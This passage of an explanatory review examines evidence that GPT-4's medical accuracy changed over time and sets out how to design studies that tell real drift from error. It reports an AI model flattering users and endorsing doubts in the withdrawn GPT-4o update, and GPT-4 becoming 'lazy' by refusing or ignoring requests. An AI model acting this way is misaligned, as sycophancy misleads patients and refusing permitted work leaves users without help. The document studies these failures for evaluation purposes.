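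Only one of the 28 exams was medical, and it was by far the longest, with 1,080 questions from a self-assessment programme for doctors. The base model scored 77.9% on it and the RLHF model 74.7%, a net loss of 34 correct answers. That loss would be statistically significant if no more than about 300 questions had changed between right and wrong, and the true number was probably well below that. The two publications therefore roughly agree on medicine, with GPT-4 scoring about three points lower after RLHF.

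Some of the gap that Nori's group found may have come from how it asked the questions. Each model had to answer with a single token, and the researchers used an API setting that pushed it towards the available answer letters. They rewrote the prompt as a conversation for chat models, while the base model presumably received the original version, which broke off just before the answer. Pre-training teaches a model to continue a text like this. The released model had been trained to converse, but the single-token limit prevented it from explaining its answer.

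The effect of the examples also suggests that the format mattered. On the self-assessment, five solved questions about other patients cut the gap from 3.5 points to 1.7. They can't have restored much lost medical knowledge, so they probably helped the released model use what it already had. But the single-letter format can't be the whole reason, because OpenAI's medical exam showed a similar loss even though its prompt included worked examples and the models wrote an explanation before choosing a letter.

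These comparisons also cannot isolate the effect of safety training. RLHF trained GPT-4 to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers at the same time, and either goal could have lowered the medical scores. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to train two versions that differed only in their safety training. Nori and colleagues thought that better fine-tuning, perhaps with specialised medical data, might avoid the loss altogether.

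### Is three points enough?

Both publications compared a model that had no RLHF with one that had all the RLHF done by March 2023. They did not compare the March and June snapshots. The June snapshot had some further training, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much.

Between March and June, GPT-4's score fell about four points on the US licensing questions and about six on the radiology quiz. On the published case reports it fell 13 points or more, if Reese and colleagues identified the versions correctly. For safety training to explain these results, three months of adjustments would have to have lowered medical accuracy at least as much as all the RLHF before GPT-4's release did.

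Safety training could have caused the reported fall in accuracy, since fine-tuning can have large side effects and listing diagnoses for a difficult case may be easier to disrupt than answering a multiple-choice question. But a steady trade-off between accuracy and safety would more likely produce a smaller fall. Changes in format, stricter marking or chance would need to explain only part of the published differences for the rest to look unremarkable.

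### Speed, cost and the rumours

A company can save money by building a smaller network, storing its numbers less precisely or training it to write less, and any of these may change the answers. But a lower price or a higher speed doesn't by itself show that a model has changed.

Lowering costs was one of OpenAI's aims for GPT-4 Turbo. When it launched the model in November 2023, OpenAI said it had "optimized its performance" so that it could lower its prices. It also called the model "more capable" and didn't explain where the savings came from. When Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo did worse on the quiz cases, they recommended more fine-tuning with medical data and did not mention cost in their conclusions. GPT-4 Turbo was also trained on newer text, so comparing it with GPT-4 can't isolate the effect of making the model cheaper. Its probable success on the UK exam is also hard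 to reconcile with a general loss of medical ability.

The claim that OpenAI secretly made GPT-4 worse to save money is older than GPT-4 Turbo. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* traces it to an alleged leak of the model's design in 2023, when a widely viewed post accused the company of cutting quality to save computation. Peter Welinder, then OpenAI's vice president of product, denied it on 13 July, writing that "we make each new version smarter than the previous one", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"*. He suspected that people were noticing faults they had previously missed because they were using GPT-4 more heavily.

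Within a week OpenAI acknowledged that some tasks might have got worse, so Welinder's statement can only be true of the models overall. His explanation could account for users' impressions, but not for a lower score on the same set of questions. The accusation of a secret cut remains a rumour, and the lower scores are no evidence for it. Matei Zaharia, one of the researchers in the Stanford and Berkeley comparison, confirmed that his group wasn't suggesting there had been one.

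In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, meaning it refused or ignored too many requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT account acknowledged the complaints on 8 December. In posts reproduced by the news site Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI wrote that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and that the change "certainly isn't intentional". It added that only some prompts might be affected and that its staff could take a long time to notice. By early February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that the problem should be much reduced, according to Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*.

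GPT-4 scored lowest on both Gupta's radiology questions and Shi's telephone interviews in January 2024, during this period. The timing suggests that laziness may have lowered the scores, but the evidence is weak without figures for how long or complete the replies were. A new version may not have caused the first drop in Gupta's study either. According to OpenAI's dates, the same version of GPT-4 produced both scores if the group ran its November test after November 11 and its December test by December 8.

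Another cause OpenAI proposed is that separate training runs on the same data could produce models that differed noticeably in how often they refused and how well they did on tests. "Training chat models is not a clean industrial process", it wrote in a post that the trade publication CIO Dive quoted. OpenAI gave no figures, but if such differences amount to a few points on medical questions, GPT-4 could have lost those points simply because OpenAI trained it again.

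### When users' approval competed with candour

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how competing training goals made GPT-4o worse in one update. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 because it had made the model too agreeable, or sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

To update a model, OpenAI has it write replies to many prompts and scores each reply with several reward signals, which measure things like whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, so the weight of each signal affects how the updated model behaves.

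Suppose a patient is sure his chest pain is only indigestion. A frank reply might score 0.9 on the company's main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a soothing reply might score 0.6 and 0.9. If approval carries 20% of the weight, the frank reply has the higher total, 0.80 to 0.66. At 50%, the soothing reply does, 0.75 to 0.65. Training would then push the model towards soothing replies, even though nobody had decided to make it less frank.

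The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

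OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. The automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions, and it then withdrew the update.

This case makes the explanation from Li's group more credible as a general mechanism, because it shows that a company can add a reasonable goal, accidentally weaken another, and miss the damage because its tests cover other things. But the competing goal here was user approval, and OpenAI regarded the result as a safety problem, so the case isn't evidence that making GPT-4 safer in 2023 made it worse at diagnosis.

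OpenAI published no medical accuracy scores for the update. A medical exam might not have revealed the problem, since exam questions rarely involve a patient pressing the doctor to agree. A better test would include each question twice, once worded neutrally and once with the user insisting on a wrong answer.

### Anthropic's faulty servers and faster defaults

Worse answers can also come from equipment faults, as happened at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had deteriorated. Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in its infrastructure, which InfoQ (2025) summarised:

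- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong place. At its worst, for an hour on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A wrong server setting corrupted the output of three models, starting on 25 August. It lasted until 28 August for two of them and until 2 September for the third.
- A compiler bug disrupted the step that shortlists likely next tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

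In *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load". Anthropic hadn't intended to change any of the models. It had fixed all the faults by 12 September and closed the incident five days later, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

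Anthropic's account doesn't include medical scores, but the 16% figure can be used to estimate how severe such a fault would have to be. If a researcher had run a whole medical exam during that hour, accuracy on the affected answers would have had to fall by about 37 percentage points to lower the overall score by six. The same fault would have had a smaller effect on a test run over a longer period. It could easily have ruined a few answers without causing a significant difference in the score.

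In 2026 Anthropic said it had given up some quality for speed, a case closer to the "inference speed" that Li's group mentioned. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming assistant, from high to medium, because the screen appeared frozen while the model worked through long problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) lists this as one of three changes behind the complaints.

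On 16 April, Anthropic also added an instruction for the model to write less. Combined with other changes to the prompt, it made the model's code worse, and the company removed it four days later. Anthropic's own tests had at first failed to reproduce the problems users were reporting.

The underlying models stayed the same, and API users weren't affected. Someone who tested Claude on medical questions through Claude Code in March could therefore have got worse answers than a colleague who sent the same questions to the same model through the API. The GPT-4 studies that used the ChatGPT website are the most exposed to this kind of change.

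### What each cause would look like

The proposed causes should leave different traces in a model's answers:

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| New habits of format or wording | Accuracy recovers when researchers reword the prompt or re-mark the saved replies |
| Stricter safety training | More refusals, mainly on sensitive subjects, with little change in accuracy on the questions the model does answer |
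| Pressure to save time or money | Shorter answers, with larger losses on problems that need several steps |
| Lost medical knowledge | Lower accuracy under every reasonable prompt |
| A fault in the service | A sudden drop that affects some requests, includes unrelated tasks and later reverses |
| Variation between training runs | Gains on some subjects and losses on others, with no obvious pattern |

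Of the proposed causes, an increase in refusals would be the easiest to find in saved replies. If refusals alone caused GPT-4's fall on the US licensing questions, the June snapshot must have declined about 5% of the questions (16 or 17 out of 340) that it would otherwise have answered.

Shorter answers are harder to interpret because they matter only if the missing text would have helped. When Nori and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before choosing an answer on the licensing sample exam, it did no better than when it answered directly. A different step-by-step prompt helped on radiology exam questions. So a model trained to write less might keep its score on one medical test but lose several points on another.

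If GPT-4's performance recovered under a new prompt, that would show that the model still had the medical knowledge, but not why its behaviour had changed. For instance, training in function calling could have led it to give terse, structured replies that worsened its answers to medical questions. That would be a side effect of a competing goal even though no medical knowledge was lost. The explanation from Li's group is about OpenAI's reasons for changing the model, and it is compatible with several rows of the table.

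A temporary fault is the only proposed cause that can be detected just by repeating the same test. On Shi's telephone interviews, GPT-4's agreement with the reference answers fell and later recovered, which is consistent with a temporary fault. But the tests were months apart, so they can't show whether the drop was sudden. Running even a few dozen questions daily would have narrowed down when the drop happened.

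Researchers outside OpenAI have no good way to test for variation between training runs, because they see only the version that the company releases. OpenAI could train the June model twice from the same starting point and give both copies the same medical questions. If their scores differed by four or five points, variation between runs would be enough to explain a fall of that size between March and June.

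## What the studies share, and how to tell real change from error

The main studies of GPT-4's medical performance over time differ so much in design that performance can fall in one and rise in another without the results conflicting.

| Study | Test | Items | GPT-4 version tested | Runs per item on each date | Change in score | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, first study | Radiology quiz cases | 287 | March and June 2023 snapshots | one | down 5.9 points | unclear |
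| Chen and colleagues | US licensing questions | 340 | March and June 2023 snapshots | one | down 4.2 points | no, only a mismatch rate |
| Reese and colleagues | Published case reports | 75 | March and June 2023 snapshots, but the first label is doubtful | one | down 13 or 17 points | no |
| Eriksen and colleagues | Multiple-choice cases | 38 | March 2023 and a newer version | five for March | slightly down | unclear |
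| Krishna and colleagues | Radiology exam questions | 150 | "GPT-4" in ChatGPT | one | down 4 points, not significant | probably |
| Payne and colleagues | Radiology exam questions | 106 | "GPT-4", months apart | one | none | unclear |
| Gupta and colleagues | Radiology exam questions | 172 | "GPT-4", by month | one | down 8 points | no, only a mismatch rate |
| Li and colleagues, follow-up | Radiology quiz cases | 287 | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) against older published scores | one | down | no |
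| Aronson and colleagues | Articles on gene variants | 72 | three named models through Microsoft | few at first, 20 at the end | no clear direction | unclear |
| Shi and colleagues | Telephone interviews | 321 | "GPT-4", by month | one | down 4 points, then up 4 | unclear |
| Baskaran and colleagues | UK licensing questions | 191 | "GPT-4" in the website's menu | one | up 6 points with options, 14 without | yes |
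| Ozturk and colleagues | Bowel-disease questions | 102 | "ChatGPT-4" | one | none | unclear |
| Souto and colleagues | Brazilian residency questions | 1,041 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | one | up 4.6 points | no, an unpaired test |

All four groups that compared the March 2023 version with a newer one reported a fall in performance. Their tests ranged from licensing questions to open-ended diagnosis, so a fault in one type of test can't explain all four results. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because four results would point the same way by chance one time in eight, and a group that found no difference had less reason to write about drift.

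The two clear rises in performance come from Baskaran's and Souto's groups, which waited a year or more between tests and used public questions that the newer models might have been trained on.

Only Chen's study and Li's first study clearly compared two dated GPT-4 snapshots. Neither reported repeated runs of the medical test. Aronson's group repeated its runs, but mostly at the end. No study in the table clearly combines named snapshots, several runs on each date and a paired test.

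### A study that could separate drift from error

To test whether a later version is worse at diagnosis, researchers should request both versions by their dated names, directly from the provider, so they know which model answered. They should also send the questions to both versions in the same week and in random order. A server fault or heavy traffic would then affect both versions about equally, and any change to the prompt would apply to both.

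This comparison would show whether two versions differ. To find out whether a snapshot changes while keeping its name, the researchers would have to repeat the whole test months later. If the older snapshot fell from 80% to 75% and the newer one from 78% to 73%, a change to one model couldn't explain both falls. The provider's servers, the researchers' software or the marking would be more likely causes.

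An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, would help narrow down these possible causes. The researchers would keep their own copy, run it on the same computer in both rounds, and have the same people mark its answers. If its score also fell by five points, the software or the marking must have changed. If its score held steady while both GPT snapshots fell, a change by the provider would be the more likely cause. GPT-3.5 partly served this purpose in Li's first study, but OpenAI could change GPT-3.5 too. A control can be inexpensive. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) quotes a radiology study that ran a version of Llama 3.2 on a graphics processor, which needed 22 GB of memory.

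Each version should answer every question several times, in a new chat each time, to measure the variation between runs. Mass General Brigham recommended such repeats after Aronson's study.

For open-ended answers, researchers should mix the two versions' replies together and remove anything that identifies the version, including formatting such as bold headings. They could also include some replies twice to check whether each grader scores them consistently. In a later round, the graders should get a sample of the old replies along with the new ones. If they give the old replies lower scores than before, they have become stricter.

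Researchers should report two scores, one for the raw replies and one after correcting for format. If only the uncorrected score falls, the change is in the format. They should also count refusals, empty replies and incomplete replies separately, because a marking program may record all of them as wrong diagnoses.

Researchers need to test for change with several prompts because small differences in wording can greatly affect a model's output. Park and colleagues describe a study of liver scans in which "Calculate the LI-RADS category" and "Determine the LI-RADS category" produced substantially different outputs (LI-RADS grades the risk that a liver lesion is cancer). A fall in performance with only one prompt would suggest that the model's behaviour had changed, while a similar fall with every prompt would suggest that it had lost a capability.

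Finally, doctors should write new questions for the test, and the researchers should turn off web search. Otherwise a newer model might do better because the answers were in its training data or turned up in a search. Ideally, the researchers would keep half the questions back for the later round, since the provider will have received the others.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose the later version is truly five percentage points worse and 15% of the questions change between right and wrong. Then 10% go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. With *n* questions, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about √(0.15/*n*) from chance alone.

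A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, half of all studies would miss it. For 80% of studies to detect it (a power of 80%), it has to be another 0.84 standard deviations from zero, or 2.8 in total:

0.05 = 2.8 × √(0.15/*n*)

*n* = 2.8² × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 470

Only Souto's study had more than 470 separate questions or cases. (Shi's group had about 1,570 answers, but they came from 321 calls.) On the same assumptions, these are the chances that studies of various sizes would detect a true five-point fall:

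| Study | Items | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues | 75 | 20% |
| Payne and colleagues | 106 | 26% |
| Krishna and colleagues | 150 | 35% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 172 | 39% |
| Baskaran and colleagues | 191 | 43% |
| Li and colleagues, first study | 287 | 59% |
| Chen and colleagues | 340 | 66% |
| Souto and colleagues | 1,041 | 99% |

Studies the size of Payne's and Krishna's would usually miss a five-point fall. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the changes they detect. With 75 cases, a difference has to be at least about nine points to be significant, so a study of that size could detect a true five-point fall only by overestimating it.

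The number of questions a study needs depends on what share of answers change between right and wrong. It needs about 310 questions if 10% change, as in the Amboss study, and about 780 if 25% do.

Repeated runs can reduce the number. Suppose two runs of one version differ in correctness on 10% of questions, so that chance accounts for 10 of the 15 points. Averaging five runs of each version cuts that part to 2 points and leaves the other 5 unchanged. Putting 0.07 into the formula instead of 0.15 gives about 220 questions. (McNemar's test can't handle averages, so the researchers would use a paired *t*-test, which compares the average difference per question with how much the differences vary.)

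The shorter test would require about 2,200 requests instead of 940. The extra requests are worthwhile if doctors have to write the questions and a program can mark the answers. If doctors have to mark every reply, writing more questions may be easier.

### Reporting rules and how well researchers follow them

Two checklists cover many of the gaps in these studies. The first version of MI-CLEAR-LLM, a list of minimum reporting items for tests of language models in healthcare, appeared in September 2024. Its six items were mainly for studies that used chatbot websites. In 2025, Park and colleagues expanded it to eight categories and added items for APIs and models that researchers run themselves. Under the expanded list, researchers should report the exact model version if possible, the date of the queries, the full prompts, the temperature, the number of attempts and any overlap between the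 test and the training data. The group warns that an interface labelled "gpt-4o" may be running any of three snapshots without notice.

TRIPOD-LLM is broader, with 19 main items and 50 subitems. In *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to report the model's version, its settings (including maximum reply length) and the date on which a closed model answered. If people judge the answers, researchers should also report the judges' qualifications, the instructions they received and how well they agreed. In February 2026, an international group added another checklist, the *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*.

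These rules would have resolved some of the doubts about GPT-4. For example, MI-CLEAR-LLM encourages researchers to publish the whole script that sent the questions. With that script, readers could see whether Reese's group requested gpt-4-0314 or just "gpt-4" in July 2023. But a study can follow both MI-CLEAR-LLM and TRIPOD-LLM and still be a poor test of drift, because neither requires researchers to test old and new versions side by side or to hide from the markers which version wrote each answer.

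Two audits found that many researchers left out basic details. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) checked 159 studies published in leading medical journals up to June 2024. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) checked 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024.

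| Studies that reported | Ko and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model's version | 96.9% | 27.6% |
| The date of the queries | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| The full or exact prompt | 49.1% | 41.1% |
| The number of attempts | 15.7% | 22.8% |

The two groups probably defined a version differently. Suh's group required the exact one, while Ko's may have accepted a name such as "GPT-4". The figure from Suh's group is more relevant to drift because its standard was stricter.

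Suh and colleagues also compared studies from before and after 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online. The share that gave the exact version rose only slightly, from 26.6% to 28.7%, and the share that gave full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. This isn't good evidence that the checklists failed, because the later studies came out within about five months, and many of the researchers must have finished their experiments before they could have read either checklist.

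### Detecting a changed model from its answers

Researchers can test whether a model has changed without grading its answers. They send the same prompt many times, save the replies, repeat this later and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance. Suppose the prompt asks for the most likely cause of a fever and cough, and a model answers "pneumonia" in 70 of 100 replies in March and 50 of 100 in June. The difference is 2.9 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about 0.4% of the time. This method takes much less work than a medical exam, but it can't show whether the model got better or worse.

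*Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes several ways of auditing an API as versions of this problem of comparing two samples of text. The researchers released the million replies they used to evaluate different tests. The replies came from five models, some of them from altered copies such as quantized ones, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares an API's replies with those of a reference copy that the auditor controls. This works for open-weight models, which many companies host, but outsiders have no copy of GPT-4. The paper also considers a dishonest provider that sends only some requests to a different model. If one request in ten went to the substitute, any difference would look a tenth as large, and an auditor would need about 100 times as many replies to detect it. The prompts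 also have to look like ordinary traffic, or the provider could recognise the test and answer it with the advertised model.

For a closed model such as GPT-4, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) is more suitable, because it compares an API's replies with its earlier ones. The researchers designed it to be cheap enough for widespread monitoring, and tried it on fine-tuned and pruned models (ones with some parameters removed) as well as live services. Formally, the method tests whether the model's parameters have changed. But a new system prompt, which the paper lists among the changes providers make, would also alter the replies without changing the parameters. Moving the model to different hardware might do the same. A positive result is therefore evidence that something in the service changed, but finding the cause requires further investigation.

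A hospital could run such a test every day and repeat its full medical exam only after an alarm. A 5% threshold would produce a false alarm about every 20 days even if nothing changed, so the hospital would need a stricter one. At 0.1%, false alarms would occur about once every three years.

### A dated snapshot that seemed to change

An experiment with GPT-4o shows how easily researchers can misidentify the cause of a change. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to judge another model's work. A program chose among 11 instructions, such as "Solve step by step", and gave more weight to those whose results GPT-4o preferred. Liu measured how much practice on one kind of task changed the weights the program later learned on another. A score of 0 meant the earlier practice made no difference.

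In May 2026, the score averaged 1.18 over eight repetitions and was never below 0.74. In June, it was exactly 0 in all eight. Liu requested the same snapshot both times and concluded that a silent update was "the only plausible explanation".

Chance can't explain such a large difference, but it has other plausible explanations. Liu sent the requests through api2d, a proxy company that passes them on to the model's provider. It might have used a different model, changed a setting or failed to return GPT-4o's verdicts properly. OpenAI's promise to keep its dated snapshots fixed doesn't cover what a proxy does.

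Liu's own rerun makes a silent update less likely. On 27 June, Liu requested the same snapshot through another service, DMXAPI, and the effect was back. The average scores were 1.25 and 1.01 for two variants of the program, with no zeros in ten repetitions. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot between May and June, it would have to have changed it back by 27 June. A fault at api2d or in Liu's program is a simpler explanation. (Liu describes the rerun as a completed replication on the official API, but writes elsewhere in the paper that nobody had attempted one.)

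The exact zeros also suggest a fault. To get 0, the program must finish with the same weights whether or not it practised on the other task first. That would be extremely unlikely if it was working normally, because it chose instructions at random and adjusted their weights after each verdict. The weights may never have changed, perhaps because the program received no usable verdicts. Liu discarded another GPT-4o result as a "data artifact" when its weights were all equal and its accuracy was zero, and the June zeros should have been treated with the same suspicion.

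Liu could have tested these explanations by sending identical requests through both services on the same day and saving the raw replies. The snapshot is still available, so someone could run the experiment through OpenAI's own API.

### Empty answers from GPT-5.2

A limit on the length of replies can look like a failure of medical judgement. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 clinical scenarios, ten times each, to see whether they withheld help that a patient needed. In 22 pairs of scenarios, the same problem came once from a patient and once from a doctor. GPT-5.2 returned no text in 86 of its 600 replies. In the paired scenarios, 73 of its 220 replies to doctors were blank, but none of its 220 replies to patients were.

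Gringras's software labelled 85 of the 86 as "content-filtered", because it applied that label whenever a model used more than 100 tokens and produced no text. But all 85 used exactly 2,048 tokens, the maximum Gringras allowed, and none of GPT-5.2's visible replies reached that limit.

GPT-5.2 can reason in text the user doesn't see before it writes an answer. It probably used up its allowance on this reasoning and had none left for the reply. A filter is a less likely cause, because it would have had to stop 85 replies at exactly the same length. Gringras didn't record the code OpenAI returns to show why a reply ended, so the cause remains uncertain.

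Including empty replies reversed one of the study's results. IatroBench scores the harm from missing information on a scale of 0 to 4, and an empty reply gets a 4. With the empty replies included, GPT-5.2 seemed to withhold more from doctors than from patients, by 0.52 points. Without them, it withheld more from patients, by 0.41 points. Gringras found a difference in the same direction in the other five models.

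The same fault could create an apparent decline between two versions. Suppose a new version gets 90% of questions right when it can finish its answer but returns nothing a third of the time. It would score 60%, so a more capable model that reasons for longer could look much worse than its predecessor. GPT-4 had no hidden reasoning stage, so this can't explain its lower scores in 2023. A related problem affected GPT-3.5 in the mathematics tests by Chen and colleagues. Its June snapshot wrote out much longer calculations and sometimes reached the length limit before giving an answer.

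IatroBench also shows a risk of using AI models as markers. Gringras had Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash score the same 767 replies. Their scores matched on fewer than 30% of the replies, and Claude's scores for missing information averaged 0.91 points higher. The two models followed different marking procedures, but a research group that changed its marker between two rounds could still mistake a change in marking for a change in the model being tested, as could a group whose doctors had become stricter. An open-weight marker would at least stay the same between rounds.

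### What researchers can still check

Without access to the March and June 2023 snapshots, researchers can't give them new prompts or unpublished questions, or measure how much the snapshots' answers vary between runs. If nobody measured something at the time and the saved replies don't contain it, it is probably lost.

Saved replies still allow much checking. Chen and colleagues released the model's responses, so anyone can match the medical answers question by question, run an exact McNemar's test, and see how much of the four-point fall came from wrong answers rather than refusals or unreadable answer letters.

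If Reese's archive contains both sets of answers to the original narratives, a new panel could mark all 150 lists without knowing their dates, which would remove any change in marking standards. The archive would show which snapshot answered in July only if it also includes the model name from the requests.

Li's group could do the same with its radiology answers if it kept them. With one list each from the March, June and GPT-4 Turbo versions for 287 cases, it would have 861 lists for each type of input.

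An archive has to include the replies as well as the scores. For 245 of the 785 evaluations behind IatroBench's main results, Gringras kept the scores for missing information but lost the other scores and the written reasons for them. Readers can recalculate the averages for missing information but can't reproduce the results that depended on the lost records.

Researchers could still run the full comparison on the two remaining GPT-4o snapshots, with new questions, several prompts and repeated runs, and save every reply before the shutdown in January 2027.
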